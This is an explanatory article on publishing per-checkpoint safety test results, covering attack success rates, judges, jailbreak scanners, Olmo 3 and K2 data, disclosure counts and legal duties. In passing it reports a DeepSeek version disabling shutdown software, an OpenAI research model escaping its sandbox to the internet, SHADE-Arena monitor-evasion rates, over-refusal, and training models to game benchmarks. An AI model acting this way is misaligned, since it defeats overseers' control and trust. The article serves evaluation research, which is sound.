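# Publishing safety evaluation results for each model checkpoint

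## Checkpoints, attack success rates and safety scanners

The text a large language model produces depends on billions of numbers called weights, which training adjusts over weeks or months. At intervals the developer saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, partly to recover from crashes and partly to compare the model at different points in training.

Developers also test models for safety, most often by sending harmful requests and counting how many the model fulfils. They usually publish results for the finished model in a system card, a document released with the model that describes its tests, risks and safeguards. Some developers and outside researchers run the same tests on several checkpoints and publish a figure for each. To interpret these figures, readers need to know roughly how training works and exactly what a safety test counts.

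### One model from pretraining to release

Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because the institute published the data, code and intermediate checkpoints along with the final weights. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes every stage of the models' development. The largest reasoning model in the family, Olmo 3 Think 32B, has 32 billion weights and writes out its reasoning before it answers.

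In pretraining, the model first learned to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across 5.5 trillion tokens of text. The team then ran a shorter stage, called midtraining, on text rich in mathematics, code and worked answers. They ran it twice in parallel, on 100 billion tokens each time, and merged the two results. Finally, they used another 100 billion tokens to teach the model to handle long documents. These stages took about 47 days and produced a base model, which is good at continuing text but has had little training as an assistant.

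Post-training, the set of stages that shape how a model responds, took about nine more days. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learned to imitate about 2.25 million example answers, of which roughly 86,000 came from safety datasets. Preference training followed, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which the model learned to favour the better of two answers to the same prompt. The final stage was reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model wrote its own answers and a checking program or another model rewarded the good ones. The RL prompts covered mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat, with no separate domain for safety.

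The institute released the model after 750 steps of RL, continued the same run to 2,300 steps, and released the result as Olmo 3.1 Think. The two releases are checkpoints from one training run, though users might take them for separate models.

Safety can improve or worsen at any of these stages. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) ran the same tests on twelve checkpoints of the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3. On SORRY-Bench, a collection of harmful requests, the base model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of requests. After the SFT stage of the Instruct branch (the version that answers without visible reasoning), the figure was 3.0%. DPO then raised it, and RL lowered it only to 3.9%. Someone who tested only the final model would have seen a large improvement over the base model but missed that the SFT checkpoint did slightly better.

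### What people call a checkpoint

Strictly, a checkpoint is any saved state of a model, including states that nobody meant for use. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) lists several of these for the 32B base model, from 15,000 to 656,000 steps into pretraining. They all share one model name, and only a revision label such as "stage1-step15000" tells them apart.

Developers also use "checkpoint" to mean a candidate for the final model. For the SFT stage, Ettinger and colleagues trained several versions with different learning rates (which set the size of each adjustment to the weights), compared them on a suite of benchmarks, and tried the best ones on informal questions. The SFT checkpoint they chose is a weighted average of two of these versions. No training run produced these averaged weights, so a step number could not identify the checkpoint.

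Customers of a commercial model use a dated version of it. The sample report in *garak* (Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues, 2024), a paper on a testing tool of that name, covers "gpt4-0613", a dated version of OpenAI's GPT-4. Such a release version consists of the weights, a system prompt (standing instructions that the operator places before the conversation), sampling settings and perhaps filters. An operator can change the other parts without changing the weights, and Derczynski and colleagues note that live deployments change, sometimes from one day to the next. People who download open weights supply the other parts themselves, and careful ones record which files they used. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026), for example, ties each of its checkpoints (base, SFT, DPO and final) to a snapshot hash, a fingerprint of the stored version.

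### The parts of a safety test

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) give a useful notation for the parts of a typical test. The tester starts with a set of harmful goals, each written as a base prompt P, such as a request for help building a phishing website. An attack τ rewrites the prompt, perhaps by adding a suffix or encoding the text. In the simplest case, τ leaves the prompt unchanged. The system L receives the resulting prompt and runs under settings φ, such as its system prompt, maximum response length and temperature (how much chance affects the choice of each token). A judge J then reads the response and returns 1 if the attack obtained the unwanted behaviour and 0 if not. The judge may be a person, a rule that looks for certain words, or another language model.

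What remains is a rule for adding up. If each of n goals gets one attempt and one response, the attack success rate (ASR) is

ASR = (1/n) × Σ J(L(τ(Pᵢ); φ); Pᵢ)

which is to say the number of successes divided by the number of goals. With 400 goals and 48 successes, the ASR is 48/400, or 12%. The name misleads a little, as Chouldechova and colleagues point out, because the rate counts goals and not attacks. A tester who makes ten attempts on each goal has launched 4,000 attacks but still divides by 400, and if one success in ten is enough, the figure will generally come out higher than the one-shot ASR above.

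That 12% depends on many choices, including which goals are tested. Chouldechova and colleagues reread a published set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts. Of the ten on political activities, they found one that would clearly violate OpenAI's policy if fulfilled, seven that were borderline and two that violated nothing. Answering those two helpfully would raise a model's ASR without harming anyone.

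Wording can matter even more. Latif and colleagues rephrased harmful requests in 20 styles. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, fulfilled 13.1% of the requests in their original wording and 91.5% in the most effective style. The 91.5% figure is a worst case among the styles tried, so it is little evidence of how often ordinary users would get a harmful answer, but the 13.1% figure would be a poor guide to what a persistent attacker could get.

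Then come the settings. The Qwen3 models have a switch that turns visible reasoning on or off without touching the weights. At the 1.7-billion-weight size, Latif and colleagues measured 31.7% unsafe answers with reasoning off and 40.8% with it on, so one checkpoint has two correct figures. (At 8 billion weights the gap was much smaller, 18.3% against 20.0%, and narrowly missed statistical significance.)

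Attack success rates also depend on which parts of the output the judge reads. A reasoning model can work through harmful instructions in its reasoning and then refuse in its final answer, and with open weights the user sees both. Latif and colleagues therefore report one rate for the final answer and another that counts harm in either part. Ettinger and colleagues strip the reasoning before scoring in their post-training evaluations, so their results would not include harmful text that appears only there. Neither practice is wrong, but a results table is hard to use without a note on which one was followed.

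### Safety scanners

Testing a dozen checkpoints by hand would be slow, so testers use safety scanners, tools that send a suite of adversarial prompts to a model, judge the responses and report success rates. Brokman, Hofman and colleagues (2024), in *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*, examined the late-2024 versions of four scanners and found that all had the same basic design, a collection of attackers, each with its own evaluator. The attacker supplies prompts, and the evaluator, or judge, decides whether they worked.

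A scanner's attacker and evaluator can each be static or model-based. A static attacker takes its prompts from a prepared list. A model-based attacker is a second language model that writes prompts during the test, sometimes using a description of the target. In some scanners, it continues the conversation over several turns until the evaluator reports success or the attempt reaches a limit. A static evaluator searches the response for particular strings, while a model-based evaluator uses a language model to classify it.

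With a static list, every checkpoint is tested on the same prompts. A model-based attacker may find weaknesses that the list misses, but it can write different prompts each time, so some of the difference in attack success rate between two checkpoints may come from the prompts.

The tool that Derczynski and colleagues describe, garak, is an example of how a safety scanner works. It attacks a model with probes, each of which targets one kind of weakness and can send thousands of prompts in a run. Detectors then evaluate the model's outputs. Some detectors are trained classifiers, for example for toxic language, and others look for keywords. When the prompts urge a model to take on an unrestricted persona, the detector checks whether the persona's name appears in the output. This check is quick, but a response can contain the name and nothing harmful, which is one of many ways an evaluator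 can be wrong. At the end, garak leaves a log that records each prompt, the model's outputs and the detector's results.

Some tools called scanners check model files for malicious code instead of testing how the model behaves. *Beyond F1* (Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues, 2026) compares three of them, ModelScan, ModelAudit and Fickling. Such checks matter because files in Python's Pickle format can run arbitrary code on the computer that opens them. But these tools never prompt the model, so a clean result doesn't show that the model refuses harmful requests, nor do refusals show that the file is safe to open. Anyone who offers checkpoints for download has reason to run both kinds of scanner and should say which kind they mean by "scan".

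### What a low rate can mean

Suppose the attack success rate (ASR) drops from 12% at one checkpoint to 4% at the next. The model may have learned to refuse, but it may also have failed to understand the requests, lacked the knowledge to fulfil them, or produced gibberish. A judge that scores only whether the attack succeeded returns 0 in all these cases.

Latif and colleagues observe that when an attack encodes a request, a model that cannot decode it scores the same as one that decodes it and refuses. A later checkpoint may decode requests that an earlier one could not, so its ASR may rise even though it is no more likely to comply with harmful requests it understands. Very early pretraining checkpoints are an extreme case of the same problem, because a model that can barely write a coherent paragraph can hardly give useful help with a crime.

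One benchmark in the Olmo 3 suite, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), is designed to measure ability. It poses multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity knowledge that could be used to cause harm, and Ettinger and colleagues report the share of wrong answers as the safety score. Their scoring accepts only answers in the correct format, so a garbled reply counts as wrong and therefore as safe.

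Garbled and missing replies are common enough to distort results. Ettinger and colleagues found that their reasoning models quickly degenerated at low temperatures, and ran the safety tests at a temperature of 0.7. Latif and colleagues tested VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, on a benchmark called AILuminate, where it reached a final answer on only 63.8% of the 1,200 prompts. Of those answers, 140 (18.3%) were unsafe. Counting every missing answer as safe would have lowered the unsafe rate to 11.7%.

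One remedy is to have the judge check for refusal separately. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) gives its judge two sets of instructions. A response counts as a success only if it contains malicious content that would advance the harm, and as a refusal only if it clearly declines. A response that agrees to help but supplies nothing counts as neither. The StrongREJECT rubric, which *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reproduces, has the judge record whether the model refused and then rate from 1 to 5 how convincing and how specific the response was.

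A model can lower its ASR by refusing harmless questions too, so test suites often include benign prompts that look dangerous. Two benchmarks in the *Tulu 3* (2024) suite, which Ettinger and colleagues adopted for development, include such prompts. One is WildJailbreak, which has 2,000 harmful prompts in adversarial wording and 250 harmless ones in the same style. The table gives results for Olmo 3 Think 32B at four checkpoints and, for comparison, for K2-V2, a 70-billion-parameter model from another open project. Ettinger and colleagues publish refusal accuracy, which is 100% minus the ASR, so the ASRs in the first three rows are calculated from it. HarmBench is a set of direct harmful requests, and Do Anything Now wraps such requests in persona prompts.

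| | SFT | DPO | RL, 750 steps (3.0) | RL, 2,300 steps (3.1) | K2-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, ASR | 33.5% | 30.3% | 26.5% | 10.3% | 0.3% |
| Do Anything Now, ASR | 83.3% | 84.4% | 79.8% | 45.3% | 0.0% |
| WildJailbreak, ASR on harmful prompts | 82.4% | 82.5% | 74.4% | 28.3% | 0.4% |
| WildJailbreak, refusals of harmless prompts | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 7.7% | 94.3% |

The longer RL run lowered the attack success rate on all three tests, steeply on two of them, although safety was not one of its training domains. It also raised the refusal rate on harmless prompts from almost zero to about one in thirteen. Many developers would accept that trade-off, but they couldn't assess it from the first three rows alone.

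K2-V2 looks nearly invulnerable in every row but the last. Its average over the development suite was still 88.5, the highest of the models compared, because the average weights each benchmark equally and the harmless half of WildJailbreak makes up only a twelfth of it. On XSTest, where 250 of the 450 prompts are safe questions that merely sound alarming, a model that refused everything would score about 44%. K2-V2 scored 87.9%, so it must answer most plainly worded harmless questions and refuse chiefly those that look like attacks.

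## Deciding whether to publish: reasons, current practice and legal duties

A developer with safety results for a dozen checkpoints can publish all the results, only those for the release version, or none. This choice is separate from whether to release the checkpoints themselves. A company that sells access to a closed model could publish attack success rates for every training stage without releasing the weights, and an open project can release a hundred checkpoints without testing any of them for safety.

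### Finding the stage that weakened safety

Post-training consists of several stages, often run by different people using different data, and a safety result for the finished model gives only their combined effect. Developers can see where safety got worse if they have a result for each stage. In Olmo 3 Instruct, for example, DPO undid part of the improvement from SFT, so someone building on those weights might start from the SFT checkpoint or search the preference data for the cause.

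A rise in attack success rate between two checkpoints shows which training stage to investigate, but it doesn't identify the cause. Suppose the rate is 3% after SFT and 9% after preference training. The developer suspects one batch of comparisons in which raters favoured longer answers, retrains the stage without that batch, and measures 4%, which makes the batch a likely cause. If the rate had stayed at 9%, the developer would have to look elsewhere, perhaps at the training method. Outsiders can run this experiment only if they have the earlier checkpoint and the data. But publishing the rise is still useful, because other developers then know to check the same stage in their own models.

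One objection is that readers will mistake noise for trends. With 400 harmful goals, 12 successes give an ASR of 3% and 16 give 4%, a difference that chance alone could produce if the developer tested the same checkpoint twice. Across twelve checkpoints, even if the true rate never changed, the measured ASR would rise in roughly half of the eleven steps from one checkpoint to the next. A developer may reasonably worry that a journalist will report one of these increases as a safety failure.

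But a single published figure is just as noisy, and readers can't tell. A developer can mostly solve this by publishing the number of successes and goals behind each rate, along with a margin of error, and by testing the most important checkpoints more than once.

Changing the judge partway through a series can also create false trends, because a checkpoint scored by the new judge might look safer or more dangerous than an earlier one that behaved identically. The maintainers of the *MR-Eval dashboard*, a web page of attack success rates for base and SFT models, replaced a judge that agreed with reference labels 76.5% of the time with one that agreed 94% of the time. The reference labels covered 820 responses and came from the language model Claude, not from people. The dashboard records which judge produced each score and helps users find runs that still need rejudging. It names no institution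 and sits on a personal GitHub account, so its figures deserve more checking than those of an established testing body, but it documents its methods in detail.

### The cost of testing every checkpoint

One of the dashboard's many tests combines 16 persona prompts with 520 harmful goals, which makes 8,320 prompts for each model. Running this test on twelve checkpoints would mean generating and judging almost 100,000 responses.

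Attacks that adapt to the model are even more expensive. In one, a second language model rewrites the request for up to ten rounds in each of ten parallel streams, so a single goal can take 100 attempts. The dashboard's maintainers cut the list to 159 goals for some of these attacks to save money and time, but that still means up to 15,900 attempts per model.

Developers can run a fixed automated suite on every checkpoint they mean to report, and save adaptive attacks and human testers for the end of each training stage and the release candidate. OpenAI took a similar approach to frequent updates in April 2025, when it revised its Preparedness Framework, its policy for assessing severe risks. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, the company planned to use automated tests that could keep pace with models it updates without full retraining,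 and supplement them with in-depth reviews.

Even if the attack success rate (ASR) on the cheaper suite's fixed list of prompts stays flat, an adaptive attacker may find a later checkpoint easier to break than an earlier one. A developer who tests in two tiers should therefore state which tests each checkpoint received and leave the table cell blank for any test that was not run.

Cost is a weaker objection to publishing when the developer already tests its checkpoints during training to decide how to continue. The remaining work is mostly recording the settings, explaining anomalies, and having someone check the figures before publication. This still takes effort, but much less than the testing itself.

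### Showing that the released model is the one tested

Developers often finish their most expensive tests before they finish the model. If training continues afterwards, the results describe a checkpoint that users never get. OpenAI drew criticism for running some evaluations of its o1 model on near-final versions, NBC Los Angeles reported.

A developer who publishes by checkpoint can name the version behind each figure, so readers can see when a result comes from a version other than the one released. The developer can also provide evidence on whether earlier results carry over. Suppose a team runs a costly human red-teaming exercise on a candidate model and then trains it for another week. If the team runs a cheaper automated suite on both the candidate and the final version and gets nearly the same results, readers have some reason to think the red-teaming findings still apply. A large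 difference would be a reason to repeat the exercise.

Publication can also put pressure on a team to choose the checkpoint with the best score. Even an honest team that does this will report too low a figure. If ten candidate checkpoints all have a true ASR of 5%, chance will spread their measured rates on a 400-goal test by about one percentage point in either direction, and the lowest will typically be around 3.3%. A team that releases that checkpoint and publishes the 3.3% has understated its ASR by 1.7 percentage points. The team can correct this by testing the chosen checkpoint again on goals that were not used to choose it. Teams that select on a private score need to retest too, so this bias is not a reason to keep results secret.

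A harder problem arises when a team trains the model to do well on the published test. The easiest way to lower an ASR is to make the model refuse more prompts, including harmless ones, as K2-V2's results on WildJailbreak showed. The *MR-Eval dashboard* includes a separate test with 1,000 harmless prompts that sound sensitive, but its maintainers leave this test out of the overall safety ranking. Readers who look only at the ranking would therefore still favour a model that refuses too much. Publishing how often the model refuses harmless prompts in the same table as the ASR gives teams much less reason to lower the ASR this way.

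Developers can also make a model look safer by choosing which test results to publish. *HELM Safety* (2024), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, cites a count by Röttger and colleagues, who found that only 12 of the 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018 had been used to evaluate leading models by March 2024. *HELM Safety* describes the set of benchmarks that developers reported on as narrow and idiosyncratic. Some of that narrowness may be harmless, since many benchmarks overlap or go out of date. Still, a developer gives readers less reason to suspect selective reporting if it names its tests before training starts and then publishes the results of all of them for every checkpoint it reports.

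### Trends and research on training

A series of results can also show how fast safety was changing when training stopped. Someone who saw only the HarmBench result for the first release of Olmo 3 Think might have thought it had settled, but more of the same training would cut it by more than half. Comparing dated release versions can also be informative. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reports that Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group, found one DeepSeek version safer than its predecessors in several tests, though it still disabled shutdown software in 39% of tests that warned of an imminent shutdown.

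Researchers who study why such changes happen need checkpoints and training records as well as a table of rates. LLM360, an open research lab, has released more of this material than almost any other developer. Its K2 model, a predecessor of K2-V2, has 65 billion weights and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. *LLM360 K2* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes the model's release, which includes 140 intermediate checkpoints, the training code and logs, and the exact sequence of training data.

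The team divided the data into chunks that correspond to the checkpoints. If a researcher finds that the model picked up a behaviour between one checkpoint and the next, they can look up the data it was trained on in that interval. The team also published checkpoints from failed stretches of training. Twice during pretraining, the model's prediction error jumped suddenly, and the team restarted from an earlier checkpoint. Before restarting, it let the faulty runs continue for a few steps and saved the results so that others could study what had gone wrong.

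Storage limited how much LLM360 could share, because each checkpoint takes up more than 100 gigabytes. The team had saved 360 checkpoints from the first stage of pretraining and had uploaded 120 of them by the time of the paper. Developers who can't host that much could publish results for every checkpoint they tested but weights for only a few. Outsiders could then rerun the tests only on those few.

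LLM360 also runs two online galleries. The Prompt Gallery shows how every published checkpoint responded to a fixed set of prompts. The Evaluation Gallery contains raw outputs from benchmark tests, including generated text and the scores the model gave to each option in multiple-choice questions. Publishing raw outputs lets later researchers with a better judge score them again without rerunning the model.

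However, most of this material isn't about safety. LLM360's model card, *K2*, describes general, medical, mathematics and coding evaluations, and the scores it prints are for abilities such as following instructions and answering graduate-level science questions. Liu and colleagues do list toxicity, bias and knowledge of dangerous topics among the subjects the project analyses, and the release includes the data for the chat model's safety tuning. These subjects bear on safety, but none is an attack success rate. Toxicity scores measure how offensive the text is, and tests of dangerous knowledge measure what a model could tell an attacker, whether or not it would refuse.

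### Does publication help attackers?

People who worry about misuse may be worried about releasing the weights or publishing the results, which carry different risks. Anyone who downloads an early checkpoint gets a model that hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests, while a table of results gives readers only information about weaknesses.

Liu and colleagues argue that releasing the weights of their final model adds no risk to the field, because stronger open-weight models such as Llama 3 already exist, and that open releases let researchers study safety at this scale. The argument about risk is reasonable for K2, and it probably covers the intermediate checkpoints too, since most of them are less capable than the final model. But it depends entirely on stronger open-weight models already being available, so a developer with the most capable model in the world could not use it.

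Publishing results alone carries a smaller risk. An attacker who sees an ASR of 2% for encoded requests and 40% for persona prompts knows to start with persona prompts. For an open-weight model, the attacker could find this out with a free scanner. For a closed model, the published rates might save the attacker some effort, so the developer has reason to fix the worst weaknesses first, report rates only for broad types of attack, and keep the successful prompts private. Rates for a checkpoint that the developer never deploys are less useful to attackers, who can't access it, although a weakness may well remain in the release version.

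Keeping prompts private also helps prevent contamination. Prompts on the open web can end up in the training data of later models, which may then learn to refuse the exact wording of the test while still fulfilling the same request in other words. This lowers the ASR but makes the model hardly any safer. Liu and colleagues released all their evaluation prompts, settings and raw outputs, which makes their results easier to reproduce but also makes it more likely that other developers will accidentally train on the prompts.

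A developer can publish one set of prompts, keep a second set of similar difficulty private, and report the attack success rate on both. If the rate on the public set falls from 12% to 3% over several checkpoints while the private rate stays at 11%, the model has probably learned the public prompts. When a project publishes its training data, anyone can check this more directly by searching the data for the prompts. K2's data is available in training order, so a researcher could also tell which checkpoints came before the model was trained on a given prompt and which came after.

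### What OpenAI publishes, and when

In May 2025 OpenAI supplemented its system cards with the Safety Evaluations Hub, a web page that gives results on hallucinations, harmful content and jailbreaks. Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content* also mentions results on how well models follow instructions. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development* quotes OpenAI's explanation on the page that system cards describe safety metrics at launch, while the hub would let it share them on an ongoing basis.

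That was a real addition, because a company can change a model after launch while keeping its name. But the hub's results are for OpenAI's released models and come from the same evaluations that appear in its system cards. They don't cover the stages a model went through before release. OpenAI also called the results a "snapshot" and said they did not reflect all its safety work, NBC Los Angeles reported. The company promised only periodic updates, so anyone who cites a figure from the hub should record the date and, if possible, the exact model version, and keep a copy of the page.

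OpenAI's post *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) divides model development into three stages. In the research stage, OpenAI trains and tests models in sandboxes, closed computing environments meant to keep them off the internet. Its employees then use the model for practical work, and finally the public gets access. OpenAI now evaluates both the model and its safeguards at each stage and requires a safety review before the model can move to the next one.

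A company that holds such reviews must already have evidence from before release, which is promising for anyone who wants results by checkpoint. But the reviews OpenAI describes are internal. Its staff decide whether the protections are sufficient for the model's abilities and access, an internal Safety Advisory Group may examine the decision, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the process. Requiring a model to pass a review offers some reassurance, but outsiders need the figures to judge whether the review was strict.

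OpenAI has been more open about incidents during training. The Chinese technology site IT Home (IT之家) summarises one from the same post in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. On 20 September, a research model in training exploited a network misconfiguration and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. This is important information about an unreleased model, and few companies would have volunteered it a few years ago. But it is hard to compare with anything without knowing how many times models had the opportunity to do the same and how often earlier checkpoints had tried.

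International reporting schemes have so far focused mainly on process. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which runs the Hiroshima reporting framework, asks companies to describe how they test whether a model is fit to move beyond development. In its entry in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI lists internal testing, red teaming and outside collaborations among its methods. A company can answer this question fully without reporting results for any checkpoint.

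OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) argues that third-party assessments help validate safety claims, protect against blind spots and increase transparency. These reasons apply to models in training as well as to finished ones, and a blind spot is easier to fix if an outsider finds it before release.

### Counting disclosures at nine Chinese developers

It is difficult to measure how often developers publish anything at all, because they release models in many sizes and versions and spread the information over model cards, technical reports and blog posts. SemiAnalysis, a research firm in California, tried to do so by looking at 857 releases between 2021 and 15 September 2026 from nine Chinese companies: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.AI, MiniMax and StepFun.

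The Indian Express reported that SemiAnalysis could match a published safety result to a specific model for only 31 of the releases, or 3.6%. The result was available at or before launch for nine of the 31 and came later for the other 22. The researchers found no safety disclosure for 813 releases.

These figures leave 13 releases that belong to neither group, and news accounts of the count don't explain them. For these releases, companies may have published something about safety, such as a general statement that they had tested the model, but no result for that model. This is a guess from the definitions. Counting all 13 as disclosures would raise the share only to 5.1%.

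According to Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), an Arabic news report, the researchers collected 741 product models and 116 research models, then went through model cards, release notes and technical reports. They counted only numbers or substantive findings on topics such as harmful output, jailbreaks, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities. A company's statement that it had trained a model to be safe did not count, and a result for the main model in a family did not count for its other sizes.

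This last rule lowers the total considerably. A company that releases a model in eight sizes and publishes results only for the largest gets credit for one release in eight. The rule is still sensible, because sizes can differ a great deal in safety, as the two Qwen3 models that Latif and colleagues tested did. A buyer of the smaller one who relied on the larger one's figure would be badly misinformed. However, the rule makes comparisons between companies unreliable, because some divide their models into more sizes and named versions than others. According to Arab 48, SemiAnalysis warned against using the percentages to rank companies by safety.

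SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers, so its count can't show whether Chinese companies disclose less on the same measure, or by how much. The Indian Express notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports or system cards for some major launches. Counting all their smaller models, dated versions and research releases since 2021 would give a lower share than their flagship models suggest. There is other evidence of a gap, but the gap isn't simply between Chinese and American companies. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which grades companies on their safety practices, found major gaps in risk-assessment disclosure at a group that included xAI and Meta in the US and Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud in China.

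A company that publishes no safety results may still have run tests. When DeepSeek released V3.2, its system card mentioned no safety evaluations, but Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* noted that the company might have run some without publishing them. Arab 48 reports that DeepSeek has elsewhere described evaluations and attack testing in general terms. Such a description is of little use to customers because it isn't tied to the model they are about to use.

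Some evaluators publish results without naming the models. In July 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, released evaluations of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.ai) and rated nine of them medium risk. Most of the institute's reported results are anonymous, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Stanford CRFM observed that Britain's AI Safety Institute also published results for five unnamed language models in 2024. Anonymous results can show that a kind of weakness is common, but readers cannot use them to choose a model or to see whether its next version is better.

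### What the law requires

California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that require some disclosure about the most capable models, but none requires a developer to publish attack success rates for each checkpoint. A developer's duties under these laws depend mainly on how much computing power went into a model and whether the developer has made it available to others. All three laws are recent, so a developer should check the text in force before relying on a summary.

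California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. They can put all this in a system card. In the Act, "catastrophic" applies only to events on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage, so an attack success rate (ASR) for phishing or defamation prompts would usually fall outside the duty.

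The duty can apply to a new checkpoint only if the developer deploys it, which means making it available to third parties for purposes other than developing or evaluating the model. It is harder to tell whether the duty applies when a checkpoint replaces one already in use, because the Act does not define "substantially modified". Large developers must instead explain in a published framework how they decide whether a modification is substantial.

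Suppose such a company extended a reinforcement learning run as the Olmo team did, and its model's ASR fell just as steeply. The company would need a new report if its framework required one after any large change in behaviour, but might not if the framework considered only dangerous abilities. Readers therefore have to check the company's own framework first to tell whether a missing report is a breach or a permitted omission.

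Developers do not have to publish a report on checkpoints that only employees use. But every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summary could cover an intermediate checkpoint if staff were already using it.

New York's RAISE Act, which lawmakers amended to follow California's approach closely, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, where California generally allows 15 days. Its publication duties, like California's, concern models that a developer deploys, so they give outsiders no general right to results from earlier in training.

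The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models to keep technical documentation that covers their testing and evaluation results, and to give it to the EU's AI Office on request. The Act presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations pose systemic risk, and their providers must also carry out adversarial testing. Those results also go to the regulator, and the public may never see them.

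The EU's Code of Practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply, adds detail for models with systemic risk. Signatories send the AI Office a report on each model when they bring it to market. They must update the report if they have reason to believe their case for accepting the risks no longer holds, for example because further post-training has made the model more capable. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a provider's later work on a model is part of the same model's life, so a new checkpoint is not automatically a new model, but it can still require an updated report. Signatories publish a summary only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

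The Code also comes closest to requiring testing at each checkpoint. Signatories must run lighter evaluations at set points during development, which they can define by training compute, development stage or other criteria. A company that follows the Code should therefore have a series of results for each of its most capable models, though it has no general duty to publish those results.

Companies have begun to explain how they will meet these rules. In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company's practices fit California's law and the EU Code (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI also has an older Preparedness Framework, which uses its own definitions of catastrophic risk and does not depend on legal compute thresholds. A model can therefore fall under one framework and not the other, so readers of an OpenAI safety report need to know which one the report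 is meant to satisfy.

Legal duties to publish are weaker elsewhere. The United States has no comprehensive federal requirement for public disclosure, as Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute notes in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*. China's binding rules mainly govern applications and their effects on users, according to SemiAnalysis, and do not require developers to publish risk assessments based on a model's capabilities.

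The compute thresholds also leave out the projects that publish most about their checkpoints. By the common estimate of six operations per weight for each token, training Olmo 3 32B took about 10²⁴ operations, roughly a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and K2 took about half as many. Both are far below California's threshold. The AI Act also exempts open-source models below the systemic-risk threshold from its documentation duty. The Allen Institute and LLM360 released their checkpoints by choice. Companies covered by these laws can comply without publishing results for any checkpoint except the one they deploy.

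## Choosing the checkpoints and tying each result to one of them

A developer who publishes results by checkpoint may have hundreds of saved states to choose from. If the developer chooses after seeing the results, they can leave out the bad ones without readers knowing. Vague labels can also lead readers to attribute a result to the wrong checkpoint. Both problems are easy to avoid, but the developer has to decide before training starts how to choose the checkpoints.

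### Choosing by a rule

The simplest rule is to test the model at the end of each training stage. For Olmo 3 Think, that would mean the base model and the checkpoints after SFT, DPO and RL, which are few enough to test thoroughly.

But safety results can change a lot within a long stage, as when Olmo 3 Think's attack success rates fell steeply during RL. A developer can catch such changes by also testing at fixed intervals, say every 500 steps. If the amount of data per step changes during the run, it is better to measure the intervals in tokens or computing operations.

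The developer should also test every release candidate and publish the results for the rejected ones, since the lowest of several measured rates tends to underestimate the true rate. Suppose a developer tests the base model, the SFT checkpoint, the DPO checkpoint, an RL run of 3,000 steps at 500-step intervals, and two further release candidates. That makes eleven checkpoints, which is manageable for an automated suite.

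The rule should cover runs that crash or continue for longer than expected. The easiest way to do this is to keep the same interval for as long as the run lasts. A developer who notices something odd at step 1,730 can still publish a result for it, but should mark that checkpoint as unplanned because they chose it for looking unusual. Writing the rule down with a date, where others can later find it, lets readers check that the developer followed it.

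### Naming the checkpoint and its configuration

A usable checkpoint identifier includes the run, the stage, the step and the parent checkpoint, or all the parents if the developer merged several. A model name and a step number aren't always enough. After each of K2's restarts, the replacement run repeated step numbers from the faulty run with different weights, and a merged checkpoint has no step number.

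Developers can also publish a hash of the weights, which changes if even one weight does. Publishing the hash reveals nothing about a closed model. Outsiders can't check the hash when it is published, but an auditor who later gets access to the weights can confirm that they are the ones the company tested. If the company compresses the weights before serving the model to customers, the compressed version needs its own identifier and at least some separate tests, because compression can change the model's behaviour.

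Results depend on the model's configuration as well as its weights. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 gives results on SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete an ordinary task and a harmful side task without arousing the suspicion of a second model that monitors it. Opus 4.6 succeeded in 18% of attempts when the monitor could see its extended reasoning, 16% without extended reasoning, and 46% when it could plan in a hidden scratchpad.

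Each result needs a record of the system prompt, sampling settings, reasoning mode, maximum response length, tools, number of attempts, external filters, test suite version, judge version and run date. Even the product's name may depend on the configuration. Anthropic has released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 has extra safeguards that block high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 lacks some of those safeguards and is open only to trusted partners. If a result named only the underlying model, readers couldn't tell which form it described.

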